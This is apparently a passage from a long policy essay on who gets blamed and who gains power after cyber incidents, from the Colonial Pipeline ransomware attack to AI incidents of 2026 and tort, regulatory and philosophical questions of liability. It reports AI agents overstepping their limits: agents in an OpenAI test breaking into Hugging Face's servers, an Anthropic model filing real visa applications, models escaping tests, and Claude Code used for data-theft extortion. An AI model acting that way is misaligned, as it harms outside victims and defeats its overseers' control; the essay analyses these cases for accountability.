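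On May 10, the FBI (2021) confirmed that "the Darkside ransomware is responsible". DarkSide supplied its ransomware to other criminals, known as affiliates. Bloomberg Government's *Colonial Hacker Group Seeks to Shift Blame for Ransomware* (2021) reports that the gang hinted that an affiliate had carried out the attack. The FBI's quick attribution therefore identified the ransomware but not who had used it to break into Colonial's network.

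Three days later, President Biden said the US government did not believe that Russia's government was involved but had "strong reason to believe" that the criminals lived in Russia, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on the Colonial Pipeline Incident* (2021). He had already said that Russia had "some responsibility to deal with this", as quoted in CBS News' *Ransomware attack on major U.S. pipeline is work of criminal gang*. He was accusing Moscow of tolerating the gang, a much less serious charge than directing it.

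Russia's tolerance of the gang was enough to make the attack a matter for diplomacy. In June 2021, Biden asked Vladimir Putin to imagine criminals in Florida or Maine attacking the pipelines that carry oil from Russia's fields, according to S&P Global's *Biden tells Putin to keep cyberattacks off energy, critical facilities* (2021). Putin denied any state involvement. In January 2022, Russia's security service arrested members of another ransomware gang, REvil, at Washington's request, and a US official said that one of them was behind the Colonial attack. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the cooperation largely ended.

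### What prosecutors gained

American prosecutors could reach the money more easily than they could reach the criminals. According to the Department of Justice, investigators followed the ransom through bitcoin's public ledger to an address for which the FBI had the private key (roughly, a password). The department didn't explain how the FBI got the key. On June 7, a magistrate judge in California approved a warrant, and the government seized 63.7 bitcoins. That was about 85% of the bitcoins paid, but they were worth only $2.3 million because bitcoin's price had fallen.

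The seizure used existing forfeiture laws. The department's Ransomware and Digital Extortion Task Force coordinated it, but officials had set up the task force in April, before the attack. The attack had a clearer effect inside the department. In early June, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco told federal prosecutors nationwide to report their ransomware cases to Washington, which let headquarters see investigations that local offices had often run separately.

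The recovery also depended on Colonial's choice to call the FBI promptly, and the Justice Department publicly thanked the company. In 2021 most companies could legally pay a ransom without telling any federal agency.

### An emergency rule that kept being renewed

Before the attack, TSA gave pipeline operators voluntary cybersecurity guidelines and didn't track who followed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026). TSA issued its first directive 19 days after the shutdown. It required operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, appoint a coordinator whom officials could reach at any time, and check their own defenses for gaps. Operators had 30 days to report the results, according to TSA's *DHS Announces New Cybersecurity Requirements for Critical Pipeline Owners and Operators* (2021). The National Security Archive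 (2021), a research group that publishes government records, calls these the first national cybersecurity requirements for pipelines.

A second directive in July went further, requiring specific protections against ransomware, a plan for keeping fuel moving during an intrusion, and a yearly outside review of each company's network design.

TSA could act without a new law because Congress, when it created the agency in 2001, let it issue emergency directives without notice or public comment if transportation security required immediate action. *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines*, a note by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, points out that TSA avoided a 2007 pipeline law that would have required public comment. The main check on an emergency directive is that it lapses after 90 days unless a board of senior officials ratifies it. That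 board includes the defense secretary, the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence, so the military and the intelligence agencies had a say in a civilian rule.

TSA's emergency power doesn't depend on who the attacker is. The Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021) gives the Colonial attack as the reason for the first directive. For the second, it cites CISA alerts about DarkSide and a Chinese campaign against gas pipelines between 2011 and 2013. If investigators had blamed Russian intelligence for the Colonial attack, TSA would probably have issued much the same orders, because the fuel shortage would have been the same.

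The directives last a year at a time, and TSA keeps renewing them. It has softened some terms, and the Federal Register's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2024) records that the reporting deadline moved from 12 hours to 24, to match the rule for other kinds of transportation. In November 2024, TSA (2024) proposed a permanent rule, with public comment this time, but had not finished it by June 2026. In *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review* (2026), TSA asked to keep collecting the companies' plans and records for three more years. It estimated that about 100 operators would spend 80,231 hours a year on this paperwork and on TSA's voluntary reviews, or roughly 800 hours each.

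The annual expiry date was therefore a weak limit. Officials had to review the directives every year, and they corrected some details when they did. But an emergency order written in less than three weeks has governed pipeline security, with amendments, for more than five years.

### A reporting law still waiting for its rule

Congress's main contribution was the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022. Once its reporting requirements take effect, companies in critical sectors will have to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

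| | Pipeline directives | TSA's proposed rule | CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Pipeline operators that TSA designates as critical | About 293 pipeline, rail and bus operators | About 316,000 organizations in 16 sectors, under the 2024 draft |
| Time to report an incident | 24 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | CISA | CISA | CISA |
| Security measures required | Yes | Yes, for most pipeline and rail operators | No |
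| Status in 2026 | In force | Not final as of June | Final rule under White House review in November |

The criminal attack on Colonial was only part of the reason for the law. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to concerns raised by both Colonial and the SolarWinds espionage, and says that fear of attacks linked to Russia's invasion of Ukraine made it more urgent. All three events exposed the same problem, that the government learned about attacks only when victims chose to report them.

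Congress was preparing to send the reports to CISA, although the FBI might have expected to receive them because ransomware is a crime. Monaco complained that the bill would leave the bureau "on the sidelines". Congress kept CISA as the recipient and required it to share reports quickly with other appropriate agencies. A reasonable argument for that choice was that companies may be more willing to admit a security failure to an agency that doesn't prosecute people.

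CIRCIA will let CISA question companies it suspects of hiding an incident, subpoena them if they don't answer, and refer them to the attorney general if they defy the subpoena. CISA can't use these powers yet because the law's reporting duties don't apply until the agency publishes a final rule. Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) reports that CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and then a target of May 2026. It missed a September target too. MeriTalk (2026) reports that CISA sent the rule to the White House on October 1 and that it was still under review on November 11. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), the rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, nearly five years after Congress passed the law.

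By then CISA may have too few people to read the reports. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026) says the agency has added more than 200 people and expects to add over 400 more in the coming months, which would replace only part of the staff it lost in 2025.

### Military operations against gangs

A military response remained possible even though the attackers had been labeled criminals. When a reporter asked Biden whether he would rule out cyberattacks on the group behind the Colonial attack, he answered "No," according to KTVZ, an Oregon television station. The group, DarkSide, announced soon afterward that it had lost control of its servers and was closing. No government claimed responsibility, and the gang may instead have run off with its affiliates' money.

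Cyber Command had already acted against criminals before the Colonial Pipeline attack. In October 2020, the Washington Post reported that the command had disrupted TrickBot, a network of at least a million infected computers run by Russian-speaking criminals. Officials feared that someone would use it to spread ransomware during the presidential election. Somebody had sent the infected computers a false update that made them look for instructions at their own address, which cut them off from the criminals. That month, Microsoft also got an order from a federal court in Virginia to disable the network's servers. The criminals rebuilt at least some of what they had lost.

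REvil was the next gang targeted. In November 2021, the Post reported that a foreign government had hacked the gang's servers and that Cyber Command had then diverted traffic from its website. One of REvil's leaders realized someone had got in, and the gang went offline. Both accounts relied on unnamed officials. General Nakasone, the head of Cyber Command, confirmed in December that the military had acted against ransomware groups, but gave few details.

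These gangs weren't foreign governments, so section 1642 didn't plainly cover either operation. The government hasn't published its legal reasoning, though it presumably relied on the president's constitutional powers or the broader law on defending the country in cyberspace. Officials could describe TrickBot as a threat to an election and REvil as a threat to critical infrastructure. When a gang can do that much damage from abroad, calling it "criminal" seems to identify the attackers more than it determines which institution may respond.

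### Extortion with a chatbot

In August 2025, Anthropic published a threat report about a criminal who had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data rather than locking the victims' files, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. According to Anthropic, Claude found vulnerable networks, collected passwords, chose which data to take, studied victims' finances to set the ransom, and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal apparently used an AI subscription to do much of the work of a gang like the one that rented ransomware to DarkSide's affiliates.

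Anthropic closed the accounts and shared technical details with other organizations. It didn't name the victims or the suspect, so outsiders can't check much of the story. No agency is known to have received new authority because of the incident. The seventeen data thefts caused no visible shortage, and no regulator was in TSA's position of holding an unused emergency power that fit the problem.

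Such cases usually give police access to evidence, one suspect at a time. In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known federal warrant ordering OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user from particular prompts. The suspect, who investigators believed ran websites for child abuse material, had told an undercover agent about some harmless prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes. The agent could then ask OpenAI who had typed them. This resembles the planted codes that Chocron and colleagues proposed, except that the suspect supplied the marker himself.

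Such a warrant is most useful if the company knows who its customers are, so investigators have good reason to want AI companies to check identities, as banks do. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking some business customers for government identification before giving them access to its most advanced models. Wider checks would help police but would also create records linking millions of innocent people to their private conversations.

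The FBI has less influence over victims than TSA does. *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* (Starks, 2026) reports that the bureau's September 2026 cyber strategy addresses hackers who use AI and urges organizations to fix software flaws continuously instead of once a quarter. The FBI can only recommend this, whereas TSA can order a pipeline company to do it.

### Does blaming the user protect the developer?

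A domestic case shows how prosecutors tend to divide the blame. In January 2025, federal prosecutors in Massachusetts announced that James Florence had agreed to plead guilty to cyberstalking. They said he had created chatbots that impersonated a university professor and had given the bots her home address, which they used to invite strangers to her house. Prosecutors charged him under an ordinary stalking law and didn't charge the companies that hosted the bots. This is unsurprising, since criminal law usually requires intent or knowledge, and a company that sells a general-purpose tool can often deny both.

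But regulators can still penalize a careless company when a criminal is blamed. In May 2022, the federal pipeline safety agency proposed nearly $1 million in penalties against Colonial, even though DarkSide had carried out the attack. Part of the reason was that Colonial had no adequate plan for running the pipeline manually, which the agency said had made the shutdown worse.

AI developers are in a better position than Colonial was because no federal agency appears to have an equivalent power to give them emergency security orders, though someone harmed by a criminal's use of a model could still sue the developer. CIRCIA would do little to make up for that missing power. A large AI company might have to report an intrusion into its own network, but if an extortionist used its model against a hospital, the hospital would probably have to report the attack.

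There is a fair argument for regulating the likely victims. A pipeline company with good passwords and tested backups is safer from every gang, whatever tools the gang uses, while limits on one American model may only send criminals to a Chinese one. The argument is weaker when one developer can see the same customer attacking 17 organizations, because the developer can stop all 17 attacks at once, while the victims may not know about one another.

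### Where control went

Blaming criminals might seem to spread power across institutions, since it involves prosecutors, judges, foreign police and private companies instead of one military command. In the first weeks after the Colonial attack, for example, the Energy Department led the federal response, the FBI traced the ransom payment, a magistrate judge approved the seizure of funds, and diplomats pressed Moscow.

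The lasting changes were more concentrated in one department. TSA and CISA both belong to the Department of Homeland Security, and the pipeline directives and CIRCIA both require companies to report incidents to CISA. Prosecutors won the part of the case that concerned the ransom, but TSA and CISA gained continuing authority over companies that had committed no crime. TSA could use its authority within weeks because Congress had granted it twenty years earlier. CISA needed a new statute and a new rule, and more than five years after the shutdown it still could not require a hospital to report a ransomware attack under CIRCIA.

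## Blaming the developer and the choice between courts and regulators

A company whose own agents break into someone else's network can't blame a criminal gang like DarkSide. Once OpenAI had said that the agents in the Hugging Face incident were its own, the remaining question was who would hold the company to account. Victims can sue a developer for their losses, and regulators can tell it how to run its tests. So far, neither courts nor regulators have gained much power from the incidents of 2026. In October the White House assigned a Pentagon official to design a system for reporting AI incidents.

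### What a victim would have to prove

Suppose that Hugging Face sued OpenAI. An AI agent is not a legal person, so any civil liability has to fall on the people or organizations around it, as the law firm HSF Kramer points out. Hugging Face would probably start with negligence, which has four parts:

1. *Duty.* OpenAI owed reasonable care to outsiders whom its tests could harm.
2. *Breach.* It took less care than a reasonable company would have. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that skipping a precaution is negligent if its cost is lower than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss.
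3. *Causation.* The lack of care led to the break-in, and a break-in was the kind of harm that a careful company would have foreseen.
4. *Damage.* Hugging Face suffered a loss that the law compensates.

Breach looks like the easiest element to prove, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and its staff let the test continue after the June 27 warning. Causation is simpler than in most hacking cases, because no outside criminal came between the company's conduct and the harm. Damage is harder to prove, because courts in many states refuse compensation for purely financial losses caused by negligence when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. Hugging Face would have to persuade a judge that taking over its servers counts as property damage, or that an exception applies.

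Some careless tests cause no loss. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. A court would have little to compensate, but a regulator could treat the episode as a warning and order changes.

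Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove a lack of care. For example, a company that blasts rock with dynamite usually pays for the damage however careful it was. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, applies this rule to uncommon activities that pose a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Hugging Face would struggle to meet that test, since the intruders took data and credentials, which isn't physical harm. Its best evidence, which would show that OpenAI's own mistakes caused the break-in, would also weaken a strict liability claim, because it would be harder to argue that reasonable care couldn't have prevented the break-in.

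Product liability requires a defect. For a faulty design, the victim typically has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Both customers and bystanders can sue. Courts used to doubt that software was a product, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

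Product liability rules mostly apply to companies that sell or distribute something. The main model behind the Hugging Face attack was never on sale. The rules would therefore be more useful to someone harmed by a commercial agent than to someone harmed by a model that escaped from a laboratory test.

An employer has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if managers knew nothing about them. HSF Kramer notes that nobody knows whether courts will treat an AI agent like an employee. If they did, a victim could avoid arguing over what OpenAI's staff should have noticed in June.

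### Why the hacking law is a poor fit

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorization. One of its offenses covers reckless damage, but the intruder must still have intended the access, so carelessness about a test is not enough. A company normally has criminal intent only if somebody who works for it does, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted to enter Hugging Face's systems. The agents' instructions confined them to one flaw in a different program.

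Victims can also sue under the act if they lose at least $5,000, but they have to prove the same violation. British law poses a similar difficulty. HSF Kramer notes that one offense in the Computer Misuse Act includes "causing an act to be done", which might cover setting an agent to work. Prosecutors would still have to prove that a human knew the agent's action was unauthorized.

If an engineer saw an agent attacking an outside company and left it running, prosecutors could argue that the engineer intended the agent's access to continue. Knowing that agents sometimes escape is much weaker evidence of intent, because a person can expect an accident without intending it.

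The Trump administration nevertheless plans to rely on existing law. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, says the task force will work with the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. The article also reports that legal experts doubt the plan because Congress and the courts didn't develop anti-hacking and product liability law with AI models in mind. The SEC faces another obstacle because the judge in the SolarWinds case refused to let it treat passwords as a matter of accounting.

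The Justice Department has also created its own task force. *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a note from the law firm Bracewell, says that prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks, before opening an AI investigation and before seeking charges. This gives Washington more control over which cases local prosecutors bring. The founding memorandum concentrates on misuse by foreign states, criminal organizations, and people or companies engaged in fraud "or other unlawful conduct", so a developer that loses control of an agent through carelessness isn't an obvious target.

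### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard, set out the standard comparison in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works through the threat of having to pay damages after an accident, whereas regulation requires precautions beforehand. He argued that the better choice depends on four factors.

Liability has the advantage over regulation when a company understands its risks and the cost of reducing them better than officials do, because the company can choose its own precautions. AI developers do know more about their models than officials. But OpenAI's staff misjudged the warnings they had, and an inspector who had seen similar failures at several companies might have done better.

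*Ability to pay.* A company that can't pay for the whole harm has too little reason to prevent it.

The threat of a lawsuit is also weaker if victims may never identify the culprit, or if the harm is spread so thinly that nobody sues. For four months, the people who run RubyGems didn't know that OpenAI's agents had flooded their site.

Administrative costs favor liability when accidents are rare. Courts cost money mainly when something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to inspect careful companies too.

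An invented example shows how the second factor can outweigh the others. A developer's agents have a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and the company can cut that chance to 0.1% by spending $50 million on better isolation and monitoring. The precautions would reduce expected harm from $100 million to $10 million, a benefit to society of $90 million, which is well above their cost.

If the developer would have to pay for all the harm, it also saves $90 million and will spend the $50 million. But suppose its assets are worth only $3 billion. It can't lose more than that, so it expects to pay $30 million without the precautions and $3 million with them. Spending $50 million would save it only $27 million, so a company that cares only about money will take the risk.

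| | Expected payment without care | Expected payment with care | Saving | Does $50 million of care pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $100 million | $10 million | $90 million | Yes |
| Assets of $3 billion | $30 million | $3 million | $27 million | No |
| Ample assets, but a 50% chance of escaping suit | $50 million | $5 million | $45 million | No |

The precautions pay for themselves only if the developer has assets of at least about $5.6 billion ($50 million divided by the 0.9-percentage-point fall in probability). The third row shows that even a very rich company will skip the precautions if victims would trace the harm to it only half the time.

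A regulator could order the developer to spend the $50 million. That works if the regulator knows which precautions are effective. If it ordered $200 million of safeguards that did no more than the cheaper ones, society would spend $200 million to save $90 million.

Shavell concluded that it is usually best to use both regulation and liability. A regulator can set a minimum standard that even a company with few assets must meet, and liability can encourage further precautions that officials don't know about. For the same reason, following the rules shouldn't automatically protect a company from being sued.

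### Gabriel Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, wants tort law to do more to reduce the risk from AI. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that negligence liability will make developers pay for too little of the risk they create. A victim has to show that the company failed to take a reasonable precaution. If nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model safe, there may be no such precaution, and a careful developer could still cause a disaster. Courts in negligence cases also rarely consider whether a company should have built the system at all.

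Weil proposes treating the training and deployment of the most advanced models as abnormally dangerous, like blasting. In the $10 billion example, a developer that spends the $50 million isn't negligent and would owe nothing if an accident happened anyway. Under strict liability, it would still face an expected liability of $10 million and would have to decide whether the project was worth that much.

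Strict liability alone does nothing about harms too large for anyone to pay for. Weil therefore proposes compulsory insurance, and punitive damages for smaller accidents that come close to a catastrophe. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $100 million, but no company could pay a trillion dollars. If the model also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind, a court could award $1 billion in punitive damages for that accident. The developer would then face an expected cost of $100 million before any catastrophe, while it could still be sued.

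This is clever, but it would need a large change in the law. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the victim's actual loss would be constitutional. If the smaller accident cost $20 million, Weil's punitive award would be 50 times that amount. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and experts disagree enormously about that chance.

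Another objection to strict liability is that developers pay for the harm but don't receive all the benefits. If a model helps researchers find a drug, most of the gain goes to patients. Liability could therefore stop a company from releasing a model that would do more good than harm. This worry is reasonable for ordinary uses of AI, but less convincing for an internal hacking test with the safeguards off, where the company controls the whole activity and outsiders can do little to protect themselves.

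Compulsory insurance could correct the incentive in the $10 billion example, because an insurer would charge a careless developer about $90 million a year more than a careful one, assuming the risk is annual. But this would work only if insurers were willing to sell the policy. After NotPetya, they narrowed their cover for the largest state-backed cyberattacks, and they might do the same with AI. If no insurer offered the required cover, the requirement would amount to a ban.

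### Who acted after the summer's incidents

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chairs the Senate subcommittee that oversees disaster management. *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he sent OpenAI 16 questions and a broad request for documents, due October 1. He called the company's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that it had redacted important details from its report. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) notes that he also asked, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" A spokesperson responded to Kapko by pointing to the report OpenAI had published. Hawley's letter was only a request, and forcing the company to respond would take a subpoena.

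The FTC has more power. On September 30 one of its officials confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The agency can demand documents and testimony, and it can sue over "unfair" practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs its benefits. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of that rule, but it often settles for an order that requires a security program and outside audits for 20 years, and it can seek penalties if the company breaks the order. Such an order would let the FTC oversee an AI company for years without any new law.

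| Who | What it can demand | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|
| Senate subcommittee | Documents and testimony, with a subpoena | Nothing directly |
| FTC | Documents, testimony and written reports | Long-term orders; fines mainly for later violations |
| California's attorney general | Documents and testimony about possible breaches of state law | Civil penalties and court orders, if a judge agrees |
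| Private plaintiff | Internal records and testimony, usually after a judge lets the case proceed | Compensation and occasionally punitive damages |
| Australian parliamentary committee | Documents and witnesses in Australia | Nothing directly |

California's attorney general is well placed because several leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are based in the state. The Australian parliamentary committee investigating the breach of the country's Medicare portal would have trouble enforcing a summons against engineers in San Francisco.

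A private suit could reveal as much as any of these inquiries, but only if the victim chooses to sue. In its first statement, OpenAI described itself and Hugging Face as partners in dealing with the breach. A victim that needs the developer's logs and future business may well prefer to settle quietly, which would keep the evidence private.

House Republicans have proposed separating the search for causes from the question of who should pay. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. The board would need a majority vote to open each investigation. It could not enforce rules, and nobody would face liability based on its findings. That might make engineers more candid, but victims would still need evidence from somewhere else.

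### State and European rules

California passed SB 53, the first of the main US laws on frontier developers, in 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Both laws require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act puts similar duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. HSF Kramer notes that the European Commission's power to enforce those duties began on August 2, 2026, two weeks after the Hugging Face attack became public.

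| | Time to report an incident | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney general |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | European Commission |

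The European penalty is by far the largest for a big company. For one with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model or order a company to withdraw it from the market, which neither state law allows officials to do.

The definition of an incident may matter more than the reporting deadline. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in at Hugging Face caused neither. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke that behavior and only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the company had nothing to report. In Europe, HSF Kramer says, whether an incident must be reported depends on its consequences. It may also depend on whether the duty covers a prototype that was never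 on the market.

None of these rules pays the victim. California's legislature tried to change that in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Mehta Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor’s Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, call the bill modest because it would have made companies liable only for mass casualties or damage above $500 million. They complain that the expert report Newsom commissioned afterward did not substantively discuss liability, and say lawmakers might expect him to veto a similar bill.

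Illinois lawmakers considered the opposite approach. SB 3444, a 2026 bill that OpenAI supported, would have shielded frontier developers from liability for some of the largest harms if they had published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. By Shavell's reasoning, this is a bad trade. Companies are least able to pay for the largest harms, so the law already gives them too little reason to prevent those harms, and a published report is a weak substitute for an inspection.

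Newsom's next proposals would give state officials more power. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reprints his November 18 announcement, which cites dozens of incidents in which models escaped from tests. The recommendations include mandatory independent testing during development, wider incident reporting, and authority for the state to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to build its successors. Independent testing during development is the most relevant to the Hugging Face attack, because the main model was still in the laboratory. The strongest recommendations would presumably need new legislation.

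### The November advice on liability

In October the Super Intelligence Force warned AI developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It then put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing the process for AI companies to report incidents. The task force didn't discuss new laws or regulations at its first meeting, according to UA.News' *Trump task force to commission report on AI risks*.

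On November 12 the task force advised federal agencies to ease their enforcement policies on cyber incidents for at least 12 months, so that companies would be more willing to report them. It argued that AI has improved attacks so much that the old standards for judging a company's defenses may be out of date.

Reports differ on which companies would benefit from liability relief. A Bloomberg story, relayed in Arabic in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, says the purpose was to get AI companies to report serious incidents. But Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies whose defenses AI has overwhelmed. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' summary of the recommendations, carried in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), also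 refers to companies "affected by AI-driven cyberattacks" and asks for stronger protection for operators of critical infrastructure. CNA quotes a spokesperson's statement that also mentions infrastructure providers.

The advice therefore seems to be mainly for victims. Hugging Face would qualify if it reported in good faith, and so would the power company in the earlier example. OpenAI would have a good claim if somebody hacked its systems, but a much weaker one if its agents attacked another company. However, the summary extends the relief to companies that voluntarily report "vulnerabilities and incidents", so a developer that reported such an attack could argue that it qualifies too.

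The advice is for agencies to use less of the power they already have. It doesn't transfer power from courts to agencies, and it can't stop a customer or a state attorney general from suing. Courts could become more important as federal regulators hold back, but private plaintiffs often rely on documents that a regulator's investigation has uncovered, so fewer investigations may also weaken their lawsuits.

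Security officials are more likely to gain power. If companies report more because they fear less punishment, the information will go through a process that a Pentagon official designed for a task force led by the Director of National Intelligence. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also sits on the task force, and he attended the November meeting while his agency was investigating the AI industry. That doesn't prove he will drop a case, but an AI company's lawyers could quote the advice to him in settlement talks.

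To protect companies from private suits as well, the administration would need Congress to act. Some senators have proposed a telecommunications security bill that would limit companies' liability and the states' power to enforce the law. In EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, Alan Butler, the privacy group's head, calls the bill a "dangerous proposal" at a time when AI is finding security flaws much faster. Companies would have less reason to fix those flaws if nobody could make them pay for the damage. The case for an exception is strongest when a company reports early and had taken reasonable precautions, but those precautions already give it a defense to a negligence claim.

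## Blaming the model and who then takes charge

A developer facing a lawsuit or an investigation may say that nobody told its model to do what it did. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether anyone is to blame in such cases. In October 2026, three US agencies gave these events an official name, and the White House put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of its new AI task force.

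### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns from experience is harder for them to predict and control. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

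Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers can say they warned the army that the weapon would make its own choices. The commander didn't choose the target. Punishing the weapon makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow thought somebody must be answerable for deaths in war, so he considered using such weapons unethical.

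In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that "responsibility" covers several different things, and that a case can lack one without lacking the others. The right-hand column applies their categories to the invented power company.

| Gap | What is missing | How it might look after the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Nobody intended the blackout or could have foreseen it |
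| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the action to the people it affected | Engineers can't say why the agent opened the breakers |
| Public accountability | An official who can answer for it in public | A regulator approved the agent without understanding it |
| Active responsibility | Someone who saw preventing the harm as their job | The developer and the power company each relied on the other to watch the agent |

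The gaps need different remedies. Better records would help engineers explain what happened, and a rule could make one company responsible for watching the agent, but neither would give a prosecutor someone to charge.

Many lawyers reply that there is little or no gap. The law already holds people responsible for things they can't fully predict. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite, an employer for a driver's crash and a manufacturer for a defective toaster. On this view, a company that uses an agent has delegated a task and must answer for how the agent does it. Daniel Tigard makes a related argument in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), that our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology.

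This is a good way to determine who should pay, although American courts haven't yet decided whether to treat an agent like an employee. It works poorly for deciding whom to punish, because most serious crimes require a guilty mind.

### Testing each party for act and intent

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) looks for that guilty mind in five scenarios, mainly under English law. He asks whether the user, the developer, the agent and the people it hires online for physical jobs ("taskers") each committed a criminal act and intended it.

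In one scenario, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. Neither the user nor the developer intended a crime. The law treats the agent as software, which can't have a guilty mind. The taskers who worked for the agent are guilty only if they knew what they were helping to do. If they didn't, nobody can be convicted, even though the victims have lost their money.

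The five scenarios and four parties give 20 outcomes. Krook finds clear guilt in only one, where a user deliberately orders a crime. Ten depend on negligence or on what somebody knew or intended, and the other nine end without liability. These numbers make the gap in liability look wider than it is. Five of the nine concern the agent itself, which can't be guilty in any scenario, and justice requires only one guilty party for each crime.

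Krook rejects the idea of punishing the agent. If a court shut down one copy, the user could open a new chat and carry on. If it banned the whole model, the penalty would fall on every other customer. He would rather hold users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers for public harm and systemic risks.

His scenario with an anonymous user is the most relevant to attribution. Without the logs, nobody can tell whether the agent followed its orders. To conclude that a model acted on its own, investigators must show that no instruction existed, which is hard without a complete record of what the agent read.

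### The excuse that California banned

Since January 1, 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants in civil suits from arguing that an AI system they developed, modified or used caused the alleged harm autonomously.

Suppose the power company sued the agent's developer in California. Under AB 316, the developer couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent chose on its own to open the breakers. But it could still argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen what the agent did, and it could support that argument with evidence that the agent acted independently. The power company would still have to prove negligence or a defect, and Matthias's problem of prediction would remain.

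Jay Clayton said that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. Taken literally, that is strict liability, which no federal statute imposes on AI developers. Clayton can't award damages, but he can put pressure on a company. He said of the visa applications that Anthropic's agents filed, "We immediately told Anthropic, you need to get in there and assist" the organizations affected (MeriTalk, 2026).

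### What counts as uninstructed

The federal government published its definition on October 16, 2026, in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The document contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a civilian agency in the Commerce Department. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

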